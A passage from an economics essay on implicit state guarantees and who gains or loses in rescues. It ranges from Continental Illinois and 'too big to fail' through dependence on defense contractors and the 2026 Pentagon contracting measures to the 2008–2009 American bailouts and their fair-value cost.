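On September 19, 1984, a congressman asked Conover whether he could foresee letting one of the 11 largest banks fail. Conover admitted that regulators had no way to manage such a failure at the time. Congressman Stewart McKinney responded, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail."

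McKinney made the phrase famous, but newspapers had been using it since at least July. In its history, the FDIC prefers "too big to liquidate", because Continental stayed open but its shareholders and managers suffered much as they would have in a failure. Isaac denied that there had been a bailout. The R Street Institute more accurately calls the rescue a bailout of the bank's creditors.

Shareholders of some other banks seem to have taken Conover's answer as good news. In *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, O'Hara and Shaw (1990) found that around the time of his testimony, shares rose at the banks investors thought he meant and fell at other banks. Investors relied on the Wall Street Journal's account of which banks the policy covered, which differed from what Conover had intended. An implicit guarantee therefore depends on what investors believe, and an official can create one by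 accident.

This can be true even though Continental's own shareholders were on course to lose nearly everything. As with Halden Grid, owners can gain from the prospect of a rescue that would wipe them out, because lenders who expect it charge less interest.

### Why a guarantee to lenders helps owners

The economist János Kornai described a related problem in socialist Hungary, which he called the "soft budget constraint". State firms that lost money year after year had little reason to control their costs, not only because the government helped them but also because they expected it to cover future losses.

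Governments can try to remove the expectation of help by promising not to give it, but such a promise suffers from time inconsistency. In a well-known 1977 example from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, a government announces that it will not build flood defences on an empty plain. People build houses there anyway, because they know the government will protect them once there are enough houses.

In 1983 and 1984 the FDIC handled 13 bank failures by paying uninsured depositors only part of what the bank owed them, to teach large depositors to be careful. Most of these cases came in March and April 1984. The experiment ended in May, when the FDIC promised to pay all of Continental's depositors and other creditors in full. In 1991 Congress tried to make such rescues harder with a law requiring the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank. But the law allowed an exception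 for threats to the whole financial system, if the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary agreed.

A hypothetical example shows how much the expectation of rescue can be worth to a bank's owners. The owners have 5 invested in the bank, which can make a bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 and a 10% chance of losing 120. The bet loses 3 on average (a gain of 9 minus a loss of 12), so society would be better off without it.

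If the bet fails, the owners can lose only their 5, which leaves 115 for somebody else to pay. The bank's collapse would cost the economy 400, so at that point the state prefers to pay the 115. The lenders know this and charge nothing extra for the risk.

If they expected no rescue, they would want 11.5 on average, a tenth of 115. They could collect this only when the bet wins, so they would have to charge about 12.8 each time, which is more than the 10 the bank would win.

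| What lenders and owners expect | Owners' result if the bet wins | Owners' result if it loses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rescue | −2.8 | −5 | −3 |
| Rescue of lenders; owners wiped out | +10 | −5 | +8.5 |
| Rescue of lenders and owners | +10 | 0 | +9 |

The prospect of a rescue leads the owners to take the bet, which they would otherwise decline, even though they know they will lose all their shares if it fails.

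The state can wipe out the owners in a rescue, as defenders of rescues often point out and as the FDIC did at Continental. In this example, that lowers the owners' average gain only from 9 to 8.5, while the cheaper borrowing is worth 11.5 to them. That would explain why shares in the big banks rose after Conover's testimony, though O'Hara and Shaw's result also fits a simpler explanation, that investors hoped shareholders would be treated better in the next rescue.

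The example probably exaggerates the effect. Lenders can't see every bet a bank makes, so even without a guarantee they would not price each one so exactly. Competition may also force banks to pass some of the savings on to customers. A manager who expects to be dismissed after a rescue may refuse a bet that the owners would like, which is one reason to remove managers as well as owners.

Small banks can also get government help if enough of them get into trouble at once. Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole showed this in a 2012 model of what they called "collective moral hazard". In their model, the government can cut interest rates, which helps all banks but has a large cost however many need it. Suppose the cut costs the economy 500 and each bank failure costs 100. The government will let one bank fail but cut rates to save ten. Each bank then has a reason to take the same risks as the others,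 because a bank that fails alone gets no help. A rate cut also comes with no conditions, so the owners of the banks it saves keep their shares.

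## 1993–2026: military suppliers the Pentagon cannot replace

When Congress guaranteed Lockheed's loans in 1971, the Pentagon could still buy most kinds of weapon from several companies. It lost much of that choice after the Cold War, partly through its own policy. In 1993 the deputy defense secretary, William Perry, told industry executives at a dinner that the shrinking defense budget could not support all their companies. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, named the dinner "the Last Supper". The Pentagon then let merging contractors charge some of their restructuring costs to the government, because it expected the mergers to save more than the government paid.

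Prime contractors deal directly with the government and hire the other suppliers. In aerospace and defence, their number fell from 51 to 5 during the 1990s, according to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). The remaining five were Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The department's contractor counts for particular weapons show that much of the decline was over by 1998, when the government sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman.

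| American suppliers of | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Launch rockets | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The 2020 figure for launch rockets covers only Boeing and Lockheed Martin. It omits SpaceX, which had been launching American military and spy satellites since 2017, so the state was less dependent in that market than the table suggests.

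The Pentagon acknowledges that studies found no strong link between consolidation among its suppliers and the cost of weapons programmes. It worries more about shortages and about suppliers with little reason to improve. Companies competed for half of the Pentagon's contract money in 2020, but for major weapons and equipment the competed share is usually between 15% and 40%.

### Why a second supplier takes years

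A company that develops a weapon often becomes the only one able to make or repair it. Under the Pentagon's rules, whoever paid to develop a component generally gets the stronger rights to its design. A contractor can therefore withhold the drawings of a few parts that it financed itself, even if taxpayers paid for everything else. This leaves holes in the government's set of drawings, a problem known as "Swiss cheese" data rights, and makes the set of little use to a rival. The law forbids the Pentagon to make extra rights a condition of winning a contract. It can negotiate for them, but it has the most leverage before it chooses a winner.

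GAO reported in 2023 that only about 55% of F-35 fighters were fit for a mission that March. The military could not take over more of the repairs from contractors, partly because it lacked the technical data. In 2025, GAO found similar gaps in the technical data for other weapons.

A rival with complete drawings would still need the tools and trained staff, and would then have to prove that its product worked. SpaceX had been flying its own Falcon 9 rocket since 2010, but the Air Force still took about two years, from 2013 to 2015, to certify it to launch military satellites.

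Keeping a second supplier also costs money in years when nothing goes wrong. In 2011 the Pentagon cancelled a rival engine for the F-35 after spending about $3 billion on it, because finishing it would have cost nearly $3 billion more. Pratt & Whitney, now part of RTX, remained the only supplier. The Heritage Foundation's *The State of Competition in the Defense Industry* (2022) warns the Pentagon against artificially creating competition where it does not arise by itself. That advice is sensible if the only aim is a lower price, but a second supplier also lets the state punish the first, and a budget comparison of two engines leaves that benefit out.

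### How the government bars a supplier

A federal agency can stop buying from a company without going to court. An investigator or contracting officer sends evidence of misconduct to an official who decides on suspensions and debarments. If the evidence is adequate (an indictment is enough) and the government needs immediate protection, the official can suspend the company at once. The company then has 30 days to object. A suspension normally ends within 18 months unless legal proceedings have begun.

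Debarment is a longer exclusion, generally of up to three years. The official's proposal to debar a company immediately blocks new contracts, and the company again has 30 days to answer. To debar it, the official needs a conviction, a civil judgment or evidence that misconduct more likely than not occurred, and must consider whether the company can be trusted now. A company that has dismissed the people responsible and tightened its controls can often avoid debarment by agreeing to outside monitoring.

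Both measures apply across the federal government, but existing contracts normally continue. An agency head can also allow a new contract for a compelling reason. The owners can therefore lose future income while the state still receives what it has already ordered.

In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units that sold rocket launches. Boeing had obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two were competing for launch contracts. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed Martin. The suspension lasted 20 months, but the government used waivers to buy some launches from the suspended units during that time. The rest of Boeing kept selling to the military.

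When the Air Force penalized Boeing by giving its launches to Lockheed Martin, Boeing's owners lost money, but the satellites could still reach orbit on Lockheed Martin's rocket. In December 2006, with the government's approval, the two companies combined their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. After that, the Air Force could not have repeated the penalty because it no longer had a competitor to give the launches to.

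### The dispute over "too big to debar"

BAE Systems, a British arms maker with a large American business, pleaded guilty in March 2010 to misleading the American government about its efforts to prevent corruption. It paid about $400 million in fines, and over the next year federal agencies awarded it contracts worth more than $6 billion. Stevenson and Wagoner (2011), in *FCPA Sanctions*, use the case to argue that some contractors have become "too big to debar". The FCPA is the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials. In their view, the government depends so heavily on a few large firms that they are virtually immune from debarment, and fines are too small to deter them, especially as most bribery goes undetected. They want the government to spread its contracts among more suppliers so that prosecutors can credibly threaten debarment.

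Comparing the $400 million fine with $6 billion in sales, rather than with profit, makes the fine look smaller than it was. If BAE earned a 10% profit on those contracts, the fine took about two-thirds of it. The point about detection is stronger, because a company that expects to pay $400 million for one offence in ten faces an average cost of only $40 million per offence.

Tillipman (2012), in *A House of Cards Falls*, replies that they misunderstand what debarment is for. Federal rules allow debarment only to protect the government, not to punish past misconduct. An official who debars a company that has reformed is breaking the rules, whatever the company's size. The law firm Sheppard Mullin makes a similar case in *Mandatory Debarment for FCPA Violations?* and calls debarment the corporate "death penalty". The House passed a bill in 2010 to require debarment for foreign bribery, but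 the Senate did not act on it.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that only 2 of 427 foreign bribery cases had led to debarment, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the "Too Big to Debar" Problem a Problem?* (2015). That low rate doesn't settle whether governments spare companies because they depend on them. The cases involved individuals and companies of many sizes, so something other than dependence must explain much of the leniency. Comparing large and small American contractors that had committed similar offences would be a fairer test. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a large company can more easily afford the lawyers and compliance staff who persuade officials that it has reformed.

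Tillipman is right about the legal purpose, but the RTX case complicates her argument. In October 2024 RTX agreed to pay more than $950 million because its Raytheon business had bribed a Qatari official and misled the Pentagon about the cost of Patriot missiles and a radar system. It signed deferred prosecution agreements, under which prosecutors suspend charges against a firm that pays and promises reform, and accepted an outside monitor. The Pentagon, which debarment exists to protect, was one of the victims, yet RTX remained free to win contracts. Its reforms may have justified that, but the Pentagon had few other suppliers of such missiles, so nobody can tell whether an easily replaced company would have received the same treatment.

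### SpaceX in 2025

By 2025 SpaceX had replaced United Launch Alliance as the leading supplier of military launches. That April the Space Force planned to give SpaceX 28 of 54 launches, United Launch Alliance 19 and Blue Origin 7. NASA had less choice because SpaceX's Dragon was the only American capsule regularly carrying astronauts. Boeing's Starliner had developed faults on its first crewed flight in 2024 and returned from the space station without its crew.

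On June 5, 2025, as Elon Musk publicly attacked President Trump's budget bill, Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk, who controls SpaceX, replied that the company would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately, but he took this back within hours.

After the president threatened to cut off SpaceX, the administration reviewed the company's contracts to see what it could cancel. Officials concluded that most of them were vital to the Pentagon and NASA, the Wall Street Journal reported that July.

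Musk was also vulnerable in his quarrel with Trump. SpaceX relied on the government for much of its income, and shares in Tesla, his car company, fell 14% on the day of the quarrel. Owners can use their other businesses to put pressure on the state, but in this case Tesla made Musk easier to pressure. The episode is weak evidence about whether the state can discipline a supplier it depends on, because Trump threatened Musk for his opinions and not for breaking the law, and both men may have been bluffing.

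If Musk had carried out his 2025 threat to decommission SpaceX's Dragon spacecraft, the president would have had no obvious way to keep it flying without him. The surviving seizure clause from 1948 covers goods made exclusively for the armed forces, which probably excludes a capsule for NASA's astronauts. Keeping Dragon flying would also have depended on SpaceX's engineers staying to work for someone else.

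### The 2026 measures

Trump's executive order of January 2026, *Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting*, accuses many of the older contractors of favouring investors over production. It declares that underperforming contractors may not pay dividends or buy back their own shares, "effective immediately".

The sections that put this into effect are milder. The secretary of war, as the administration now calls the defense secretary, had 30 days to identify contractors that were underperforming or investing too little while paying their shareholders. Each would get a notice and 15 days to offer a board-approved plan. If the plan was inadequate, the secretary could use existing contract remedies or the Defense Production Act, but had to take the company's finances into account. The secretary also had to add clauses to future contracts that ban payments to shareholders while a contractor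 is underperforming and tie executives' bonuses to delivery and output. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Issues Executive Order Prioritizing the Warfighter in Defense Contracting* (2026) told contractors to expect negotiation in the near term and the new clauses later.

Stopping payments to shareholders has the advantage of letting production continue, and shareholders can lose much less than the amount withheld. Suppose a missile maker keeps $3 billion that it would have paid out and builds a factory. If the factory's future profits make it worth $3 billion, the shareholders lose nothing, because their company is worth $3 billion more. If it is worth only $2 billion, they lose $1 billion. The government can prevent that loss by promising to buy the factory's output for long enough.

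Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman and General Dynamics spent 36% less on dividends and buybacks in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and many of the contractors increased their investment, according to the staff of Senators Mike Lee and Elizabeth Warren, cited in KSL's *Lee, Warren find common ground on limiting stock buybacks for defense companies*. The senators, who were promoting a bill to make the order law, credit the order with the change. One quarter of data is not enough to establish that, particularly when the companies were also expecting large orders. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put limits on buybacks into its version of the annual defence bill (Jamison 2026, *Senate Panel Advances NDAA Measure Restricting Defense Contractor Stock Buybacks*). By mid-July trade groups were objecting (Williams 2026, *Defense Business Brief*).

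The government has also become an investor. L3Harris makes solid rocket motors, which propel most missiles. GAO reported in 2017 that the number of American manufacturers of these motors had fallen from six to two in about 20 years. According to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*, the Pentagon put $1 billion into L3Harris's missile business to expand its motor production, and the company planned to list the business on the stock market as Axyv. L3Harris's shares rose about 5.5% in one day in October, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *L3Harris (LHX) Surges 5.5% on Earnings Beat and Rare Government Equity Stake* (2026) attributed to good results and the disclosure of the government's stake.

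A stake lets taxpayers share in the profits their orders create, as the warrants did at Chrysler. But it also gives the government a financial reason to favour one supplier over new competitors such as Ursa Major, a rocket motor maker that agreed to go public at a $2.3 billion valuation (Smith 2026, *Ursa Major to Go Public in $2.3B SPAC Merger*). In August Trump also ordered the department to invest in shipbuilding and establish a new shipyard (Edwards 2026, *White House Directs DOW to Expand Shipbuilding Investment*). New suppliers would eventually make the old ones easier to discipline, but the Pentagon itself expected in 2023 that modernizing the industry would take another generation (quoted in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*).

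The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made the government's need more urgent. One analysis estimated that rebuilding stocks of critical weapons could take until 2030 or 2031. Trump met munitions makers in June. *Trump meets munitions makers amid push to replenish weapons stockpiles* (Stone, 2026) reports that officials began by telling the executives "you're not doing enough" and ended by talking about working together.

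RTX was the administration's main target in January, when it was singled out as the "least responsive" contractor, according to Terms.Law's *Defense Contracting*. In October the Navy awarded its Raytheon business $24.4 billion for SM-6 interceptor missiles, as Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy awards RTX's Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns*. The state has found a way to press owners without stopping production, but so far it has also paid them generously, so it is hard to say whether the threats or the orders did more to raise investment.

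In November a new order required contractors to report requests from Congress and to withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts, according to Wakeman (2026), in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress*. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump's contractor gag order is an affront to Congressional oversight*, argues that this political fight will hurt contractors most and that the public will suffer too. The burden will probably be heavier for small contractors with several competitors. The threat against them is more believable than one against Raytheon, because cancelling Raytheon's missile contract would hurt the Navy.

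## 2008–2009: who lost money in the American rescues

In 2008, several of America's largest financial firms were running out of money within months of each other. House prices had fallen and borrowers were defaulting on their mortgages. Banks and insurers held huge amounts of securities tied to those mortgages, and lenders couldn't tell which firms would survive the losses.

| Firm | What the state did | Shareholders | Creditors | The business |
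|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear Stearns (investment bank), March 2008 | Lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy it | Got $10 a share, against about $170 in early 2007 | Lost nothing | Became part of JPMorgan |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (mortgage finance), September 2008 | Seized both and promised capital | Kept shares worth very little | Lost nothing | Continued |
| Lehman Brothers (investment bank), September 2008 | Let it go bankrupt | Lost everything | Lost heavily | Barclays bought the American brokerage within about a week |
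| AIG (insurer), September 2008 | Lent $85 billion at first and took 79.9% | Kept about a fifth at first | Lost nothing | Continued, but sold many units |
| Washington Mutual (savings bank), September 2008 | Closed it and sold the business to JPMorgan | Lost almost everything | Depositors lost nothing; bondholders lost heavily | Branches opened the next morning |
| Citigroup (bank), 2008–2009 | Put in $45 billion and guaranteed some assets | Kept about a quarter | Lost nothing | Continued |
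| General Motors (carmaker), 2008–2009 | Lent money, then financed a bankruptcy | Lost everything | Bondholders lost heavily | Continued, but smaller |

### Shareholders and the AIG lawsuit

AIG had sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, on securities backed by risky mortgages. As the securities lost value, AIG had to hand over more and more cash to the buyers of the swaps. On Friday, September 12, 2008, it told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of the US central bank, that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By the following Tuesday its estimate was $93 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018).

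A group of private banks drafted a $75 billion loan to AIG in exchange for 79.9% of the company, then decided that lending was too risky even on those terms. The New York Fed offered $85 billion on much the same terms. Officials wanted the shares partly to pay taxpayers for the risk. They also wanted to limit the windfall to AIG's owners, and feared that a cheaper loan would encourage other troubled companies to seek government help. Eleven of AIG's 12 directors voted to accept.

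Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the insurer's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. It sought more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders, according to the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. US* (2017), though the trial court had put the claim at over $40 billion. After a 37-day trial, the judge ruled in 2015 that the central bank had no legal power to demand the shares. He awarded the owners nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and their shares would have been worthless. The government had made a net $22.7 billion on the whole rescue, but the judge held that compensation depends on what an owner lost, not on what the state gained.

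A Harvard Law Review comment on the ruling, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, pointed out a weakness in this reasoning. A week after the ruling, in a case about raisins, the Supreme Court held that the government normally owes the market value of property it takes, and refused to deduct the benefits the owners got from the government's scheme. AIG's shares had a market price after the loan, so Starr could have asked for that price. In 2017 the appeals court ordered the suit dismissed without reaching this question, because any claim belonged to AIG itself, whose board had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*). The courts therefore never finally settled whether the central bank could take most of a company in return for an emergency loan.

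Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were shareholder-owned companies that carried the risk of default on more than $5 trillion of mortgages. In September 2008 a regulator took control of them under a new law, in a procedure called conservatorship that left the shareholders with title. The Treasury promised up to $445 billion of capital in exchange for preferred shares, which receive dividends ahead of common shares. It also took warrants for 79.9% of the common stock. The companies' existing preferred holders, who included many small banks, stopped receiving dividends and lost most of their investment. The Treasury's preferred shares at first paid 10% a year, but from 2012 it took all the profits. Shareholders sued over that change, and the courts had upheld its legality up to May 2024, according to the economist Deborah Lucas (2024), in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?*

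The owners of most large banks got much better terms. In early October, Congress created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program, or TARP, to buy bad mortgage securities. On October 13, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of the largest banks that he would instead invest $125 billion in the banks themselves. Shareholders kept control, and the government received warrants and preferred shares paying 5% a year for five years and 9% after that. Three weeks earlier, the investor Warren Buffett had obtained 10% a year from Goldman Sachs, one of the same banks.

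Citigroup, the weakest of the big commercial banks, needed another $20 billion in November 2008 and a guarantee on about $300 billion of its assets. In 2009 the government exchanged $25 billion of the preferred shares it held for about a third of the common stock, and many private holders of preferred shares did the same. The exchanges left the original common shareholders with about a quarter of the bank.

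### Creditors and trading partners

Before the crisis, Fannie Mae paid less than 0.1 percentage points more than the Treasury to borrow for ten years, because investors believed the government would cover its debts if it could not. Just before the rescue, the gap had widened to 2 points and its bonds had lost a good deal of their value, which the rescue restored. No public record lists all the bondholders, but foreign governments were among the large ones. In mid-2009, China held $454 billion of long-term debt in the category that includes Fannie's and Freddie's bonds.

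The main comparison is with the creditors of Lehman, which owed more than $600 billion when it filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. A money market fund that had lent it $785 million could no longer repay its own investors in full, and people began withdrawing from similar funds. The government rescued AIG on September 16 and guaranteed money market funds later that week. This suggests that losses to creditors can spread quickly, although the crisis was getting worse anyway and nobody can say how it would have gone if the government had rescued Lehman. Lucas (2019), in *The financial crisis bailouts*, notes that economists still disagree. Some think the government should have saved Lehman, and others think it should have let more firms fail, at least temporarily, so that unsecured creditors bore more of the cost.

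AIG's trading partners, the banks that had bought its credit default swaps, did best. In November 2008 the New York Fed asked eight of them to accept less than full value, and seven refused. PBS (2009), citing an audit by the special inspector general for TARP, reported that a French regulator insisted two French banks could not legally take less unless AIG was bankrupt. The New York Fed then lent money to a new company that bought the insured securities from the banks. GAO found that the banks agreed to end the swaps in exchange. Including the cash AIG had already given them, the banks received full face value for securities worth far less on the market.

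The inspector general objected that the government had bargained hard with the creditors of General Motors and Chrysler. But by early November AIG had already drawn about $61 billion of its government loan (House Oversight Committee, 2012), and its trading partners could see that the government was unlikely to let it fail after that. The government had given up its best threat, to let AIG fail, when it made the loan in September without first settling what the creditors would lose.

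Washington Mutual's creditors had no such protection. The bank was an ordinary insured bank, so the FDIC had a legal procedure ready for closing it. The agency took it over on a Thursday evening and immediately sold the branches, loans and deposits to JPMorgan for $1.9 billion. Shareholders and bondholders were left with claims on whatever remained, and the deposit insurance fund paid nothing. Customers hardly noticed the largest bank failure in American history, but lenders did. Wachovia, another large bank, lost funding the next day and agreed to a sale within about a week. Critics blamed Wachovia's trouble on the losses of Washington Mutual's bondholders, but Wachovia had bad mortgages of its own.

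### One weekend in October

In *Paulson's Gift* (2009), University of Chicago economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales tried to measure who gained from Paulson's October plan. They used an event study, comparing the prices of the banks' securities on Friday, October 10, just before the announcement, with those on Tuesday, October 14, just after it.

Share prices were easy to find, but many of the banks' bonds hardly traded, so the two economists estimated changes in the bonds' value from the price of credit default swaps, which insure against default. A risky bond plus this insurance should be worth about as much as a safe government bond. If the price of the insurance falls by $1, the bond has therefore gained about $1.

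Markets everywhere recovered that weekend, partly because European governments had announced rescues of their own. To allow for this, the study used GE Capital, a big lender outside the plan, as a comparison. The cost of insuring GE Capital's debt fell by about a fifth over the same two trading days, so the study subtracted the same proportional fall from each bank's figure. It made a similar correction for shares. The stock market rose 11%, and these banks' shares usually moved about 2.2 times as much as the market, so about 24 points of their 34% rise could be attributed to the market's recovery.

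The published version of *Paulson's gift* (Veronesi and Zingales, 2010) estimated that the plan raised the value of claims on the banks by $130 billion and cost taxpayers $21–44 billion, for a net benefit of $86–109 billion. Bondholders gained $120.5 billion of this and preferred shareholders $6.7 billion, according to Chicago Booth's *Paulson's Gift*. Common shareholders as a group lost $2.8 billion. The biggest gains went to the bondholders of Citigroup and of three firms that had been investment banks until that autumn, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

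Those four were also the banks most at risk of a run. A company's chance of failing usually rises from one year to the next, but swap prices implied that these banks were more likely to fail in the coming year than in the year after. The more a bank's prices showed this pattern, the more it gained from the plan. Stopping a run saves value that a sudden bankruptcy would destroy, which would explain how the banks' investors could gain more than taxpayers paid. The link between run risk and gains is suggestive at best, because only eight banks had usable data.

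The owners of a strong firm can lose money from a rescue even when they keep all their shares. Citigroup's shareholders gained about $8 billion, as did Goldman's, while JPMorgan's lost $34 billion. JPMorgan had been in less danger, so it had less to gain from the plan. Its owners may also have expected political interference, or fewer chances to buy struggling rivals cheaply.

A study of a few days cannot show what the plan did for the wider economy, as Veronesi and Zingales acknowledge, or whether it led banks to take more risks later. Morgan Stanley's measured gains are probably inflated, because it completed a separate deal with a Japanese investor that same weekend. GE Capital may also have benefited from the plan, in which case the correction removed some of the plan's real effect. The estimated cost also depended heavily on assumptions. The first draft of *Paulson's Gift* (Veronesi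 and Zingales, 2008) put the cost at $112–135 billion and concluded that the plan created no value, although its estimate of the investors' gain was almost the same as the later one. The finding that bondholders gained far more than shareholders is therefore more reliable than the estimate of the net benefit.

The two economists thought that exchanging some of the banks' debt for shares, much like the bail-in of Halden Grid, would have cost taxpayers less. But this required a change in bankruptcy law that nobody had made in time.

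### What taxpayers paid

Neither the amount repaid nor the amount committed measures the cost of the American rescues, though both are real sums. In 2012 President Barack Obama said, "We got back every dime used to rescue the banks." A 2015 Forbes article put the government's total commitment at $16.8 trillion.

Suppose a government puts $100 million into a failing bank in exchange for shares. The bank has an 80% chance of recovering, in which case the government gets back $110 million. If the bank doesn't recover, the government gets back $20 million. On average it gets back $92 million. Private investors would pay less than that for the shares, because the loss would come in a deep recession, when money is hardest to replace. If they would pay $80 million, the government has spent $20 million more than the shares are worth, and that is the fair-value cost of the rescue.

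| Way of counting | Cost |
|---|---|
| All the money at risk | $100 million |
| Average loss, ignoring the price of risk | $8 million |
| Fair value | $20 million |
| Cash result if the bank recovers | A "profit" of $10 million |

The cash result is the figure most often reported, but it would show a profit on a bad deal four times out of five. Using it to measure the cost of a rescue is like saying that a free insurance policy cost the insurer nothing because the house didn't burn down. Counting all the money at risk is the opposite mistake, because it assumes that all of it will be lost.

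Lucas used fair values to estimate the cost of the American rescues at $498 billion, or about 3.5% of the country's output in 2009.

| Part of the rescue | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 311 |
| TARP | 90 |
| Federal Housing Administration (state mortgage insurance) | 60 |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | 21 |
| FDIC (deposit insurer) | 10 |
| Small Business Lending Fund | 6 |
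| Total | 498 |

The methods differ, and some of the estimates are rough. For the FDIC, Lucas assumed a 10% chance that it would have to borrow its full $500 billion credit line from the Treasury and then fail to repay a fifth of it, or $100 billion. That gives an expected loss of $10 billion. She calls these assumptions arbitrary but plausible.

The date at which the cost is measured matters even more. In 2006 Lucas and a colleague valued the implicit guarantee of Fannie and Freddie at about $8 billion over ten years, because a collapse then seemed unlikely. The $311 billion estimate was made after house prices crashed. Yet by 2014 the Treasury had paid the two companies $187 billion and collected $245 billion from them, a cash profit of $58 billion. That figure leaves out the risk that taxpayers had carried and the backing that the state was still providing, although some commentators took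 it to mean that the companies had repaid their debt to the public.

Lucas argues that a government should count the price of risk, though some people dispute this because a government can borrow cheaply whatever it does with the money. Lucas's reason is that it can borrow cheaply only because taxpayers stand behind it. If the investment fails, they have to make up the loss through higher taxes or lower government spending.

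In *Did Banks Pay Fair Returns to Taxpayers* (2020), Thomas Flanagan and Amiyatosh Purnanandam checked the terms of the bank investments in another way, by comparing the government's preferred shares with older ones that the same banks had sold to private investors. The two kinds ranked equally if the bank failed. Across 20 of the largest recipients, taxpayers earned 11% a year, while the older shares returned 39% over the same periods. The 39% partly reflects how far prices had fallen in the panic, and few investors can have expected so much. But the government bought during the same panic and took similar risks, so it should have received more than it did.

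Lucas found that unsecured creditors gained the most directly from the rescues. Most shares in the worst-hit firms had already lost their value by the time help came, though the owners had gained earlier through cheaper borrowing. Lucas adds that cheap borrowing can also discourage risk-taking, because it makes a healthy firm more valuable and so gives its owners and managers a reason to be careful with it. In her view, the danger of reckless bets is greatest once a firm is already in trouble.

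### Managers

The government replaced the chief executives of AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac when it rescued the companies, but the big banks that took capital in October 2008 kept theirs. Executives who lost their jobs did not have to return earlier pay. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns together took out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman about $1 billion. Many of them lost fortunes on the shares they still held, but they came out far ahead of someone who had bought the shares in 2007.

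In March 2009 AIG paid about $168 million in retention bonuses to staff at the unit that had sold the credit default swaps. AIG had promised the bonuses before the rescue, and officials thought they had to honour the contracts. SIGTARP, the inspector general that had criticized the payments to AIG's trading partners, examined how much officials had already known about the bonuses. It recommended that the Treasury and the New York Fed work together on such decisions in future.

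Prosecutors charged few senior people at the largest firms. A jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers in 2009. Kareem Serageldin, a Credit Suisse trader who had hidden losses on mortgage securities, went to prison in 2014, and people often describe him as the only Wall Street executive jailed over the crisis. Prosecutors convicted a number of executives at smaller lenders. A disastrous investment is a crime only if someone lied about it, and it is hard to prove what the people at the top of a large bank knew. The lack of convictions at the largest firms is therefore weak evidence that prosecutors held back because the state needed the banks.

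### General Motors

By December 2008, General Motors and Chrysler could no longer borrow enough to operate. The Treasury estimated that their collapse would eliminate nearly 1.1 million jobs. After a rescue bill failed in the Senate, President George W. Bush lent them money from TARP, and his successor, Barack Obama, continued the support on harder terms. In March 2009, Obama's administration rejected GM's recovery plan and made its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign.

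GM filed for bankruptcy on June 1, 2009. Within 40 days, a new company financed by the US government had bought the brands and most of the factories, leaving the old shares and much of the debt with the old company. Britain had done much the same with Rolls-Royce in 1971. The US government ended up with 61% of the new GM. The old bondholders, who had lent about $27 billion, got 10% and some warrants to buy more shares. GM stopped many assembly lines for weeks that summer because it couldn't sell the cars, and closed some plants for good, but it went on making cars.

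Taxpayers eventually lost about $11 billion on GM. The Mercatus Center's *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* argues that the government distorted the bankruptcy process, and that an ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved both companies, perhaps with less intrusive help. That would have been possible in a normal year, but a bankrupt company needs new loans to pay its staff and suppliers, and in early 2009 private lenders were unlikely to offer a carmaker tens of billions of dollars.

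The Congressional Oversight Panel's *The Use of TARP Funds in the Support and Reorganization* (2009) contrasted these terms with those for the banks. The Treasury had given banks money without reviewing their business plans or requiring shareholders to give up their stakes. Part of the reason for the difference is that a court could make GM's creditors wait, as one had made Penn Central's, but not a bank's short-term lenders.

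That is a reason to protect a bank's creditors, but not its owners. Washington Mutual's shareholders lost almost everything, yet its branches opened the next morning. The government had no legal ground for cancelling shares in JPMorgan and other banks that could probably have survived without help, and it wanted those banks in the programme so that joining would not mark a bank as weak. It is harder to explain why Citigroup's original shareholders kept about a quarter of the bank when, by Lucas's figures, $19.5 billion of the $45 billion in capital it received was a subsidy.

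## 2008–2013: governments that took over failing banks

The American government took most of AIG in 2008, but it left Citigroup's existing shareholders with about a quarter of the bank. Several European governments took over whole banks during the same crisis, although their economies needed those banks just as much. These takeovers show that states sometimes seize firms they depend on.

### Sweden in 1992

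Many officials in 2008 regarded Sweden as a model. Its banks had lent heavily against property in the late 1980s and made huge losses when prices fell. In September 1992 the government guaranteed that all banks would pay their creditors in full. The guarantee lasted nearly four years and covered everyone except shareholders, according to *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026).

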